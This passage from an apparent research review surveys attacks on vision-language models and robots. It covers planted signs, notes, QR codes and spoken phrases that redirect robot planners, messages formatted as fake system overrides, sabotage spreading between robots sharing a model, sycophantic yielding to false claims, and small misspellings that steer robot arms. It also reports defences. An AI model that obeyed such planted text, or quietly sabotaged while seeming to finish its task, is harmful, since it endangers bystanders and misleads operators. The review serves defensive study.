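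Li and colleagues also found that harmful orders succeeded 29 percent of the time when the attacker gave them to the model directly, and 57 percent of the time when the same words appeared in the scene. These figures seem to come from Qwen3-VL alone. As in the experiments of Azulay and colleagues, the model's safety training on text may not have carried over to images, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model gave text in the scene more authority than its user.

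A Qwen3-VL model was the most vulnerable here, which is surprising because another version had been the most resistant on the sorting table. The attack program had refined its texts by testing them on a Qwen model, which probably made them more effective against that family. The experiments also differed because the operator at the sorting table had given an explicit order that conflicted with the note, while the benchmark defines a jailbreak as a case in which the user has given no instruction. A model that puts its operator's orders above a note might still follow the note when it has no orders.

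Other signs in the benchmark were designed to stop the robot from doing legitimate work. They cut GPT-4o's rate of successful plans for harmless tasks from 53 to 13 percent and Qwen3-VL's from 60 to 14 percent. An attacker may therefore be able to use a sign to disable even a robot that refuses to hurt anyone.

### Does it matter where the text is?

In Li and colleagues' benchmark, attacks succeeded 74 to 75 percent of the time whether the text appeared on the ground, a table, a wall or the camera lens. But the researchers pasted the text into finished pictures. A robot may be unable to read a physical sign that is too far away, at a bad angle or hidden behind a chair.

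In *Extended to Reality*, Li and Chen (2026) placed objects such as whiteboards in virtual offices, homes and streets. The text on each object instructed the model to describe the place falsely, for example to call a street a library. A program proposed positions and angles for the object, and a VLM judged how well each placement worked and whether it looked physically natural. Other models then viewed the scene along routes a robot or person might take.

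Careful placement made the attack succeed much more often. When GPT-5 chose the position and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the target, a single attempt at placement succeeded in 33 percent of views along the robot's route, and the full search succeeded in 62 percent. Li and Chen suggest that their program did well because it tended to choose walls and signposts, which stay visible from many angles. A moving robot sees its surroundings from more angles than a still camera does, but a well-placed sign appears in many of those views.

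They also wrote the text on real objects, which a person placed in real rooms and outdoors. The attacks succeeded in 56 percent of pictures with GPT-4o-mini and 52 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 216 pictures included copies that had been blurred, rotated or changed in brightness, so they show fewer than 216 separate scenes.

All these tests produced a false description rather than a movement. A sign that takes over one component's task could still affect what the robot does, because other components may treat the false description as trusted information.

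### Orders through microphones and range sensors

In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) attacked a simulated wheeled robot through its camera, its microphone and its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The robot's planner was a language model that accepted only text, so OCR transcribed labels on objects, a speech recogniser transcribed sounds, and a short program turned the lidar's distances into a written description of which directions were clear.

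The robot normally took its commands from the label on an object, so this was a weak test of whether it would put an operator's orders above text in its surroundings. The original order and the attacker's order arrived in the same text, with no separate message from an operator. A robot designed this way can tell the two apart only by their wording.

Dorzhiev ran each of three differently worded attacks 100 times on five models. Two of the smaller models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, never followed a plain request to disregard earlier instructions, but both followed the attacker's order every time when the text imitated the format of a system message. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B obeyed all three versions in every trial, and so did the smallest model, Gemma 3n. Size evidently did not protect a model, although the models also differed in their training.

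Speech recognition errors did not provide much protection either. The speech recogniser transcribed one spoken attack with a word error rate of 92 percent, but DeepSeek V4 Flash still sent the robot to the wrong place in 29 of 30 runs because the transcript contained the attacker's destination.

The lidar attack replaced real distances with false ones, and the robot turned or stopped as the attacker intended in all 90 trials. The attack gave the robot false information about its surroundings rather than manipulating it through language. It also requires access to the robot's internal communications, and Dorzhiev acknowledges that someone with that access could usually command the motors directly. Still, the experiment shows that a robot can have a good distance sensor while its planner receives only a written summary. The planner depends on that summary much as a chatbot depends on what its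 user types.

### Spreading from one robot to another

When several robots share one model, a note can affect a robot that has never seen it. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi tested this in *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), using a simulated kitchen where GPT-4o-mini directed the robots. The operator wanted the robots to put food in the fridge, and the attacker wanted them to break a mug and an egg.

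Their system couldn't read signs, so the team inserted the attacker's text directly into a robot's list of observations. A real robot might overlook or misread a sign, so the results are an upper bound on how well a real sign would work. Most conditions had only five runs.

With a single robot, the team compared text in the observations with the same text in the operator's task, measuring the share of the attacker's steps that the robot completed. With a bare order, the robot completed 20 percent of the steps when the order was in the observations and 50 percent when it was in the task, so the model seems to have given observations less authority. Two other framings removed this preference for the operator. When the order was presented as a system override, the robot completed 50 percent of the steps in both cases. When it was presented as a hygiene notice, the robot completed 70 percent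 with the order in the observations and 60 percent with it in the task.

Longer goals were harder to achieve through text in the observations. When the goal was four steps in a fixed order, the attacker achieved it 5 to 25 percent of the time with text in the observations, compared with 35 to 60 percent with text in the task. Text in the surroundings may be able to trigger a simple action but not direct a complicated plan.

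The team then gave the hygiene notice only to Alice, and Bob joined in the sabotage in all five runs. When only Bob had the notice, Alice never joined in. Nagaraja and colleagues argue that the model had already chosen Alice's action before it reached the notice, which came later in the shared prompt, among Bob's observations. That can't be quite right, because a language model processes its whole prompt before it writes a reply. The model may instead have tended to give the extra job to the robot listed later, which would also explain why Bob did most of the breaking when both robots had the notice.

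The shared context mattered: in another set of runs, Bob joined in three times out of five when one call to the model chose both robots' actions, and never when each robot had its own call. In three of the five original runs in which only Alice received the notice, the robots broke at least one of the objects and also put all the food in the fridge, so an operator who checked only the fridge would have thought everything had gone well.

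### A demonstration on a robot dog

Most of these experiments used simulations or photographs, and few used models designed for robots. A demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 used a real robot dog, the Unitree Go2, with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0, which Google DeepMind trained for planning in the physical world. Antipov (2026) reports in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* that a team called BT6 used only the robot's camera and microphone as inputs.

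In one test, phrases spoken nearby made the robot behave more aggressively. In another, the robot's camera read a QR code containing an order to find a person by the colour of their shoes, run up and jump at them, and the robot's behaviour changed noticeably. Following such an order requires vision both to read the code and to find the victim, so a robot with poorer vision would have been less dangerous.

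BT6 distinguishes three kinds of failure. In the first, an outside instruction makes the robot move against its task or its safety rules. In the second, the attacker's text or speech replaces the operator as the source of commands. In the third, what the robot saw or heard earlier makes it ignore, delay or reinterpret later orders. If the kitchen robot failed in this third way, the operator might still have trouble regaining control after removing the note.

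Antipov gives no success rates, so the demonstration shows that such attacks are possible on planners trained for robots but not how often they work. It also doesn't show whether that training made the planners more or less likely than a general model to obey an attacker. BT6 also found ordinary software flaws in the robot, but the attacks through the camera and microphone did not depend on them.

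### A check on instructions, or another way to give them?

All of these attacks delivered instructions through perception. The clearest evidence is the masking experiment, in which the models at the sorting table stopped following hostile notes once the writing was hidden. Removing the camera would also have blocked these notes, but the planner needed it to find the fruit.

What GPT-4o saw in the road could also keep it from following a written instruction, but not reliably. Burbano and colleagues show two scenes in which someone holds up a sign directing a car to go ahead while pedestrians are crossing. GPT-4o correctly gave the command to stop. When the researchers changed the colours of one of the signs and kept its wording, however, GPT-4o gave the command to go.

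Pedestrians in the road are a reason not to drive forward, whoever gives the order. The model had no comparable visual cue at the sorting table, because it couldn't tell from looking at the baskets which one the operator wanted.

Examining a sign more closely helps only a little if the robot checks for the wrong thing. Li and Chen tested a check on whether a sign's position, size and angle changed naturally as the camera moved, and attack success fell only from about 64 to about 51 percent. The check could expose a sign that didn't fit the scene, but a whiteboard that someone has put in the room looks consistent from every side. Confirming that the whiteboard is physically there doesn't establish whether the person who wrote on it may give the robot orders.

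None of these studies measured whether watching who puts up a note would help a robot. The robot would still need to know whose notes to follow. Burbano and colleagues point out that a household can list trusted people, but that this doesn't work on a public street or in a disaster zone. Ignoring all signs wouldn't work there either, because a self-driving car has to stop when a road worker it has never seen holds up a stop sign.

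## When words contradict what a model sees, which does it believe?

In the drone experiment, the sign on the debris-covered roof falsely marked it as safe but didn't order the drone to land. The drone landed there even though the debris was visible to its camera. The embodied view's most direct prediction is that when a system can perceive what a sentence describes, what it perceives should outweigh a false description. Researchers have tested this on dozens of VLMs, mostly by pairing a picture with a short text.

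### How a conflict test works

An experimenter shows a model a picture of a red bus, asks what colour the bus is, and adds a sentence saying it is blue. If the model answers "red" without the sentence and "blue" with it, it has followed the text. Other trials add a true sentence or an unrelated one, because a model that ignored the added sentences would score perfectly if they were all false.

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, gave ten VLMs 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and websites. To measure which source a model followed, they used only the cases in which it gave one answer from the image alone and a different one from the text alone. Their measure is

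$$\text{text preference ratio} = \frac{p_{\text{text}}}{p_{\text{text}} + p_{\text{image}}},$$

where $p_{\text{text}}$ and $p_{\text{image}}$ are the shares of final answers that match each source.

A model that answers "blue" may favour blue whatever it sees or reads. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) checked for this in *The Illusion of Grounding* with mirrored pairs. In one item the picture showed A and the text claimed B, and the other item swapped them. Four open models gave the same answer to both items in 28 to 41 percent of pairs, so researchers who don't use such pairs can mistake a bias towards one answer for trust in the text.

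### How often do models follow the text?

Deng and colleagues warned the models that the text might be wrong, but many followed it anyway. These are some of their results for questions about photographs:

| Model | Correct without added text | Correct with false text | Text preference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 67% | 68% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 71% | 27% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83% | 43% | 68% |
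| Claude Haiku | 50% | 26% | 83% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79% | 29% | 86% |

LLaVA-NeXT-7B read the photographs about as well as GPT-4o did, but it was three times as likely to follow the text when the text contradicted a photograph. A model's ability to read an image evidently does not determine how much it relies on that image.

The website questions asked models to identify a site's brand from a screenshot and the page's code. They come closest to real manipulation, because phishing sites often put false brand names in their code. False names cut the accuracy of the open model Molmo-7B-D from 87 to 41 percent but had no measurable effect on GPT-4o. False text inside the picture can also mislead models. In *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026), text added to photographs of places determined which country GPT-4o-mini named in 57 percent of cases.

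Models rely much more on text when they see poorly. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, tested four open models that answered 82 to 87 percent of questions correctly from the image alone. When text contradicted the image, the models gave the image's answer only 30 to 47 percent of the time. The team then blurred the images for one of the four, a Qwen3 model. At the strongest blur, it still answered 65 percent of questions correctly from the image alone, but it gave the image's answer in only 3 percent of conflicts. Steam on the kitchen robot's lens could similarly make a guest's lie much more effective, even if the robot could still make out the pan.

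### When the user insists

*Visual sycophancy* is when a model agrees with a user against the evidence in an image. In an example from *PENDULUM* (2025), a user hints at the wrong number of players in a picture, and two models then report that number.

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five reasoning models on clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and photographs designed to reveal stereotypes. They kept only the questions a model had answered correctly. The user then asserted a wrong answer as a bare statement, as a belief, with great confidence, with a claim of expertise, or with a claim that others agreed. The table shows how often the models switched to the user's answer, averaged over the five kinds of pressure.

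| Model | Pressure alongside the question | Pressure after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 24% |
| Grok 4.2 | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 54% |

When the pressure came with the question, the bare statement worked best, at 58 percent on average against 45 percent for claimed expertise. But on the sorting table, notes that invoked an authority worked best. This may be because an order has to seem to come from someone entitled to give it, while a false description only has to look like information.

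The pressure also changed the models' reasoning. Islam and colleagues took math questions on which a model had given in, restored the reasoning it had written before the pressure, and had it answer again. It returned to the correct answer 79 percent of the time.

### Do stronger models do better?

Some models resist false text, but neither size nor general ability reliably predicts which ones. In the LLaVA-NeXT family, the larger model in the table above followed false text less often than the smaller one. In *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) found no such trend across 12 open models given 6,400 false claims each. A model with 500 million parameters ended up agreeing with 4 percent of the claims, and one with 10 billion agreed with more than 99 percent.

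Every claim in that comparison was false, so a model that always disagreed would have a perfect score. The 500-million-parameter model never agreed with a claim when first given it, and three others each agreed with exactly 80.7 percent of the claims. These figures may partly reflect a fixed tendency to answer "agree" or "disagree".

Models of similar skill can also fail differently. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) tested eight VLMs on 250 scientific figures. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro described the figures about equally well, and both largely resisted false captions. But when the researchers blurred a label that couldn't be inferred from the rest of the figure, GPT-5.2 made up its content in 96 percent of cases, while Gemini expressed uncertainty in 71 percent.

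Newer generations of models show signs of progress. *To See or To Please* (2026) tested whether models answer questions about a blacked-out picture as if they could see it. Its first version counted many refusals as sycophancy, and correcting this error cut the rate from 76 to 28 percent. In the corrected results, the Qwen3-VL generation hardly ever answers as if it could see the picture, though larger models within a generation still do so more than smaller ones. But *C³PO* (2026), which adds video and sound to the conflicts, reports a large gap between people and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

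*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) tested the newest models in this research, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on pictures that defy expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. All three relied on the picture more when it was clearer, as a sensible observer would. But nobody lied to the models, so the experiment tests how they weigh what they see against what they expect, not against what someone tells them.

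### Why do words carry so much weight?

One proposed cause is the training data. VLMs grow out of language models, which have seen far more text than images. Deng and colleagues support this explanation with a mathematical argument. Suppose a model trains on $N$ text-only examples and $M$ examples with images, and let $\varepsilon$ stand for the error that arises from mixing the two kinds of data. Under their assumptions, the upper limit on the model's expected error includes

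$$\frac{M}{N+M}\,\varepsilon \ \text{ for text alone, and } \ \frac{N}{N+M}\,\varepsilon \ \text{ for text with images.}$$

With nine times as much text, tasks with images account for 90 percent of $\varepsilon$ and text-only tasks for 10 percent. A model could plausibly learn to rely on text as a result, but a limit on error does not prove that it will.

Another cause is that pictures are harder to read. A sentence states the answer, whereas a model has to work it out from the picture. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separated the strength of the evidence from the weight a model gives it. They fitted this formula to four open models on 2,765 conflicts:

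$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0.$$

Here $s$ is the model's preference for the text's answer over the image's, measured in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. $\pi_0$ is its preference before it sees either source, and $e_T$ and $e_V$ are how much the text and the image each shift that preference on their own. $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are the weights on those shifts when the model sees both sources. The formula predicted the models' preferences well.

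For clear images and intact text, the text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the visual evidence. A model can therefore follow the text even if it gives images more weight. On one set of real-world scenes, Qwen3.5 gave text about two thirds of the weight it gave images, but the text evidence was 2.9 times as strong. The text therefore contributed almost twice as much to the answer (0.675 × 2.88 ≈ 1.9).

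This analysis takes each model's response to text as given. If a model accepts almost any text when it has no picture, $e_T$ is large, and the model can be easy to mislead even if it combines its evidence correctly.

Some recent models still have trouble reading images. In *ChemArgus* (2026), four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, scored 6.5 to 7.7 percentage points lower on chemistry problems when given a figure than when given a written description of it. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 2 points higher with the figure. Shah and colleagues found some evidence that models resist false claims better when their image encoders resemble the early visual areas of the human brain, but the correlation was moderate (−0.44) and based on 12 models.

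Models accept false statements even when there is no user to please, so training on human ratings, which tend to reward agreement, can't fully explain sycophancy, though it is the usual explanation. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested ten open reasoning models on 3,000 items by inserting one false sentence, such as the wrong colour for a cap, at the start of a model's own reasoning. On photographs that the models otherwise read correctly, they recovered from the false sentence only 50 percent of the time. A harmless sentence in the same place left accuracy at 94 percent. When a written passage replaced the photograph, the models recovered 86 percent of the time.

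The models still attended to the relevant object but almost never disputed the sentence. A manipulator's lie may therefore be hard to remove from a robot's reasoning, even while the camera shows that it is false.

### Attempts to correct the balance

In Deng and colleagues' tests, telling a model to focus on the image helped only slightly, but further training helped much more. They trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples, some with true text and some with false or irrelevant text. Its accuracy with false text rose from 29 to 71 percent, while its accuracy with true text fell from 92 to 88 percent. Lyu and colleagues also had success training models on examples in which a model notices and corrects a false statement. Prompting the models to check their reasoning made them reject true statements as well as false ones.

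Pan and colleagues changed the model's internal processing instead. They found a small set of *attention heads*, components that select which parts of the input to draw on, and showed that adjusting them could make the model favour either the image or the text. Someone still has to decide in advance which source to trust. The method may also have limited effect, since Vankadaru and DuTell found that amplifying similar heads made the model answer according to the image in only 12 to 33 percent of the cases where it had followed its expectations.

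A simpler idea is to have the model look at the picture before it reads the text. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) had a model describe a picture without the accompanying text. A second call to the model then compared the description with the text and favoured the description if it was confident. On 499 strange pictures with false text, GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 8 to 84 percent.

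The gain depended heavily on the text and the model. When GPT-4o rewrote those false sentences, which Gemini had written, for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68 percent even without the extra step. One Qwen3 model did worse with the two-step method (68 percent) than when it received everything together (78 percent), perhaps because even a false sentence can point to the relevant part of a strange picture.

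### Are these models grounded in the relevant sense?

A defender of the embodied view might say that VLMs fail these tests because their words have little connection to perception. Early tests found a partial connection. *Multimodal Language Models Show Evidence of Embodied Simulation* (Jones and Trott, 2024) used sentences such as "The egg was in the skillet", which implies a fried egg rather than one in its shell. The models tested associated these sentences more closely with pictures that matched the implied shape.

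*Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* (Jones, Bergen and Trott, 2024) extended this to five features and to sounds. Its main model, ImageBind, was sensitive to implied shape and colour but not to size, orientation or volume. The lack of an orientation effect doesn't clearly distinguish the model from people, since the large study across 18 languages found no compelling evidence of one in people either.

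Adding images to training may also do little to improve a model's knowledge of the senses. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, asked 30 models more than 1,700 questions about sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body. VLMs did no better than text-only models, and the models did worst on questions about sight.

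These results suggest that VLMs have some sensorimotor grounding, though less than the label "vision-language" implies. But linking the word "egg" to pictures of eggs isn't enough to protect a model against lies. The model also has to give the picture it is shown enough weight when a sentence contradicts it. A defender of grounding could argue that these models have only seen pictures and never acted on anything, so they have had little chance to learn what happens when a description is wrong.

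### When the picture misleads

A model that always followed its camera would resist every lie in these experiments, but anyone who controlled what the camera saw could deceive it. *VisualMontage* (2026) shows that even genuine images can deceive models when an attacker selects and orders them to suggest something false, for example by rearranging frames from a recording of a launch. Models accepted the false claims, and the pictures contributed more to this than the captions did.

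Such a model would also reject true corrections. A pan just taken out of a hot oven can look normal to an ordinary camera, so a robot should believe the cook who warns that it's hot. Basavaraj and Chandel found that, relative to what InternVL3 had learned from text and images separately, it gave text only 0.68 times the weight it gave images. An ideal observer would weigh them equally on this measure.

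A model's resistance to pressure can also conflict with its openness to correction. In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, Rabby and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs for moral judgements about images, then disputed their answers without giving new evidence. Models that corrected their mistakes more often also gave up more correct judgements. Without new evidence, the models had no good way to tell which answers to change.

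### How much should the kitchen robot trust its thermometer?

Suppose the robot's thermometer reads "hot" and someone says that the pan is cold. Bayes' rule tells the robot how to combine the two:

$$\frac{P(\text{hot} \mid \text{both})}{P(\text{cold} \mid \text{both})} = \frac{P(\text{hot})}{P(\text{cold})} \times \frac{P(\text{reads hot} \mid \text{hot})}{P(\text{reads hot} \mid \text{cold})} \times \frac{P(\text{says cold} \mid \text{hot})}{P(\text{says cold} \mid \text{cold})}.$$

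The rule in this form assumes that the speaker and the thermometer make their mistakes independently, so it would not apply to a speaker who had only read the same thermometer.

Suppose the pan was equally likely to be hot or cold beforehand, so the first ratio is 1. A working thermometer is always right, a broken one reads "hot" or "cold" at random, and this one has a 10 percent chance of being broken. It therefore reads "hot" for 95 percent of hot pans and 5 percent of cold ones, a ratio of 19. The speaker, a cook, is right nine times out of ten, so the last ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. The odds that the pan is hot are 19/9, a probability of 68 percent.

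If the thermometer has an even chance of being broken, its ratio falls to 3. The odds become 3/9, so the robot should now think the cook is probably right. A manipulative guest who would call the pan cold whether it was hot or cold provides no evidence, so the ratio for the guest's claim is 1.

| Probability that the pan is hot | Thermometer 10% likely to be broken | Thermometer 50% likely to be broken |
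|---|---|---|
| The cook says that it is cold | 68% | 25% |
| The manipulative guest says that it is cold | 95% | 75% |

The cook and the guest say the same words about the same pan, but the robot should respond to them differently. To do so, it has to know how reliable its thermometer and each speaker are, which it can't learn by looking at the pan. Errors in weighting also matter, since giving the cook's statement 1.3 times its proper weight in log-odds would lower the 68 percent to 52.

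Repeating a claim should not change what the robot believes, because a guest who says "cold" three times has given no more evidence than one who says it once. Yet several of the models that Islam and colleagues tested gave in more often when the user challenged a correct answer they had already given. A second reading from the same thermometer also helps little if a fault makes it repeat the same error, so the robot would learn more from steam or a second thermometer.

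The robot can also weigh how bad each mistake would be, instead of acting on whichever answer is more probable. If burning someone is fifty times as bad as withholding a cold pan, the robot should hand the pan over only when the probability that it is hot is below 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. Every figure in the table is far above that, so the robot should keep the pan and check again, even when the cook says the pan is cold.

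## Does training on physical action change how a model responds to words?

Unlike the models in the conflict tests, vision-language-action models (VLAs) have learned to connect words with movements as well as pictures. Most experiments on how they respond to words use simulated tabletop tasks, with seemingly contradictory results. Many VLAs do much the same thing whatever the instruction, yet changing three or four letters of an instruction can make a VLA carry out an attacker's chosen task.

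### How a VLA learns from demonstrations

As *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes, a VLA keeps what its VLM learned from web text, captioned pictures and video captions, and then trains on robot demonstrations. The standard method for this last stage, behavioural cloning, makes the demonstrated movements more probable. As Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) set it out in *SABER*, training minimises

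$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t^* \mid o_{\le t}, \ell, a_{<t}^*)\right].$$

Here $a_t^*$ is the demonstrated movement at time $t$, $\ell$ is the instruction, $o_{\le t}$ are the images so far and $a_{<t}^*$ are the earlier movements. The average is over all demonstrations. A model does well by copying the demonstrator. The formula doesn't depend on who gave the instruction or whether anyone should have refused it, and a collection of completed tasks contains no refusals to copy.

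In a robot with a separate planner, the user's sentence affects the choice of steps. In a single-network VLA, it affects every movement decision. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe a loop that one can simplify to

$$A_k = \pi(\ell, o_k), \qquad s_{k+1} = F(s_k, A_k).$$

At decision $k$, the model turns the instruction and the current observation into a few movements, $A_k$, which change the state of the room from $s_k$ to $s_{k+1}$. The camera then supplies a new observation. The instruction has no subscript because the model receives the same words at every decision.

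### Many VLAs follow the scene

Researchers often test VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. Several models succeed more than 95 percent of the time. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved very slightly. When they replaced an instruction with random letters, the arm moved almost as before. When they removed the target object, the gripper still moved as if to grasp it.

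*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how ten models responded to changes in seven aspects of their tasks. Rewording the instructions lowered success by 25 percentage points on average, the second smallest drop of the seven. To find out whether the models understood the new wording or ignored it, the researchers replaced the instructions with blank ones. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of the open model OpenVLA, still did about as well as before on the tasks that involve picking out one object. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, its success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task.

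In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction from all four groups of LIBERO tasks. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 69 percent of the time, π0.5 52 percent and its predecessor π0 19 percent, compared with 94 to 97 percent when they had instructions. Fang and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(a \mid o, \ell) \propto P(a \mid o)\, P(\ell \mid a, o).$$

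The first factor on the right is the probability of an action given the image alone, and the second is how well the instruction fits that action. If every demonstration in a scene shows the same task, the image makes that task's movements nearly certain, so the instruction has little effect on the action. If this explanation is right, removing the familiar target should make the model follow new instructions more often. With the target removed, the gripper touched the object named in a new instruction in 64 percent of trials, up from 39 percent.

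A model can also respond to the words and still go to the wrong place. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six VLAs for an object other than the one they usually fetched in a scene. OpenVLA-OFT and two others went where the usual task would have taken them. π0, π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5 went to where the requested object had been during training, although it was now somewhere else.

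π0.5 had not lost track of the object. When the model processed the object's name, its attention moved to the part of the picture where the object now was. The team found two routes from instruction to movement. On one, the words pick out part of the image, which then guides the arm. On the other, the words affect the arm directly. In 200 trials with a moved object, the unmodified model reached it 29 times. Blocking the route through the image cut this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With everything in its usual place, blocking the direct route hardly mattered, and the arm reached the object 199 times out of 200.

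π0.5 has the kind of link between a word and a perceived object that the embodied view requires, and the link influences the arm's movements. But a habit attached to the same word usually overrides that link, which poses a difficulty for that view.

Newer models score better on reworded instructions. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91 percent success on the part of LIBERO-Plus that tests them. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 84 percent for another model and warns that this doesn't show that the model understands all variations in language. A model that ignored its instructions could also do well on this test.

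### Not listening is different from resisting

An agent that ignores language can't be talked into doing harm, but people can't talk it out of doing harm either. A kitchen robot that took the pan to the sink whatever anyone said would have an attack success rate of zero, because lies, forged notes and role-play would all fail. But it would also ignore its operator's order to stop, even if a child were standing in front of the sink.

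A low attack success rate is therefore evidence of resistance only if the robot still follows legitimate instructions of the same kind. Karne and Balaji (2026) included this check in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*. They took kitchen tasks such as turning on a stove and added a reason to each request. One version of the reason implied harm, another stated the harm as a fact, and a third announced it as the purpose. A fourth version gave a harmless reason of similar length.

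OpenVLA-OFT completed none of the 560 tasks that came with a reason, whether the version was harmful or harmless. It completed tasks given without a reason 19 times out of 20, and did equally well when 20 filler words were added. The failures apparently occurred because its training included no sentences of explanation. If Karne and Balaji had tested only the harmful versions, the model would have looked perfectly safe.

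π0.5 coped with the extra sentence and took no notice of its content. It completed 97 percent of the tasks with harmless reasons and 95 to 97 percent of those with harmful ones. A model like this would probably be hard to lie to, because a false remark about the pan would not change what it did. A cook's true warning that the pan was hot would presumably have no effect either.

### How small changes in wording redirect the arm

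When a VLA does respond to words, its success can depend heavily on the exact wording. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) reports that π0.5 always succeeded when told to "switch on the stove" but only 2 percent of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered its success rate by 56 points. Even for a version of π0 trained on many rephrasings, a single edit changed the success rate by up to 61 points.

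This sensitivity depended on training. For tasks in π0.5's final round of training, convoluted wording cut the success rate from 97 to 47 percent. For other tasks, it made no measurable difference (52 and 48 percent). Watts and Cui suggest that the model attends to language only where training has taught it to. They also write that VLAs do not inherit their underlying VLMs' robustness to phrasing.

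Attackers can search for such weaknesses. In 2025, Jones, Robey and colleagues showed that adding an optimised string of text to an instruction could make OpenVLA produce movements the attacker chose. Puthumanaillam and colleagues reported that a string added once at the start could keep working for many steps while the camera image changed. Controlling single movements is not enough to control a task, though, because a task such as moving a bowl to a plate takes a reach, a grasp, a lift and a release in the right order.

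Wu and colleagues trained a small language model to alter robots' instructions, rewarding it when a robot that had succeeded with the original wording failed with the new one. They trained it against π0.5, without access to the internals of any vision-language-action model (VLA). On tasks not used in training, its edits cut the average success rate of six VLAs from 93.9 to 73.3 percent while changing about 13 characters. Attack models trained for other goals made the robots take 55 percent more steps, or commit 33 percent more violations such as collisions and excessive force.

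The drop varied greatly between the groups of tasks. Two of the six models, π0 and π0.5, also appear in Fang and colleagues' test without instructions, so the two sets of results can go side by side:

| LIBERO tasks | π0: success with no instruction | π0: points lost to edited instructions | π0.5: success with no instruction | π0.5: points lost to edited instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 28% | 13 | 68% | 7 |
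| Object | 27% | 20 | 57% | 0 |
| Goal | 3% | 47 | 10% | 47 |
| Long | 16% | 27 | 72% | 13 |

The edits did the most damage on the Goal tasks, which all share one scene, so that only the instruction distinguishes one task from another. π0 also relies on words more than π0.5 does, and it lost more overall. Wu and colleagues attribute the differences between task groups to how much planning the tasks require, but dependence on words explains them at least as well. On this reading, π0.5 held up on the Object tasks because it barely depended on the edited instruction. Each loss in the table is based on only 15 trials, so the comparison is rough.

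The attacker's training penalised long edits but not changes of meaning, so some of the robots may have failed the original task because they correctly followed an altered instruction.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues ruled this out in a June 2026 study. Their attacker had to make the robot complete a different task chosen in advance, such as putting a bowl on a plate instead of a stove. The altered instruction had to read like the original and could not mention the plate. A program tested small changes to the instruction on the same model in the same scene and kept those that brought the arm closer to the attacker's target.

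The attack worked in more than 90 percent of trials on seven of nine VLAs, and in 83 and 89 percent on the other two. The average change was 3.4 characters. These rates exclude cases where the robot could not do both tasks when asked plainly. The attack also worked on a real arm. In one case the team traced through π0.5, the effect came from a misspelling of the destination, which split the word into unfamiliar tokens. When the researchers restored the model's normal internal activity for those tokens alone, its first movements no longer resembled those for the attacker's task.

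The argument from contact with the world predicted that a robot that keeps looking would discover its mistake. These robots looked again every few movements, but each new picture entered the model together with the same corrupted words. Puthumanaillam and colleagues describe the result with a bound:

$$\delta_K \le L \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \alpha^{K-1-k}\, \varepsilon_k.$$

$\delta_K$ is the distance, after $K$ decisions, between the state produced by the attacker's misspelt instruction and the state that an open order to do the attacker's task would produce. $\varepsilon_k$ is the difference between the movements that the two instructions would produce at decision $k$, and $L$ and $\alpha$ are constants that describe how differences spread. If the two instructions produce nearly the same movements at every decision, the robot ends up in nearly the same state. When $\alpha$ is greater than 1, the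 early decisions matter most.

An attacker needs many trial runs and a way to alter the operator's text, so a passer-by could not do this on the spot. The attack also doesn't fit neatly into the categories of belief, authority or willingness, because the robot accepts the operator's instruction but misinterprets it. The defences that worked best operated on the text alone. On π0.5, correcting the spelling cut attack success from 95 to 32 percent. Replacing each instruction with the nearest entry on a list of approved tasks cut it to 7 percent, but also limits the robot to the tasks on that list.

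### Why an attack need not sound harmful

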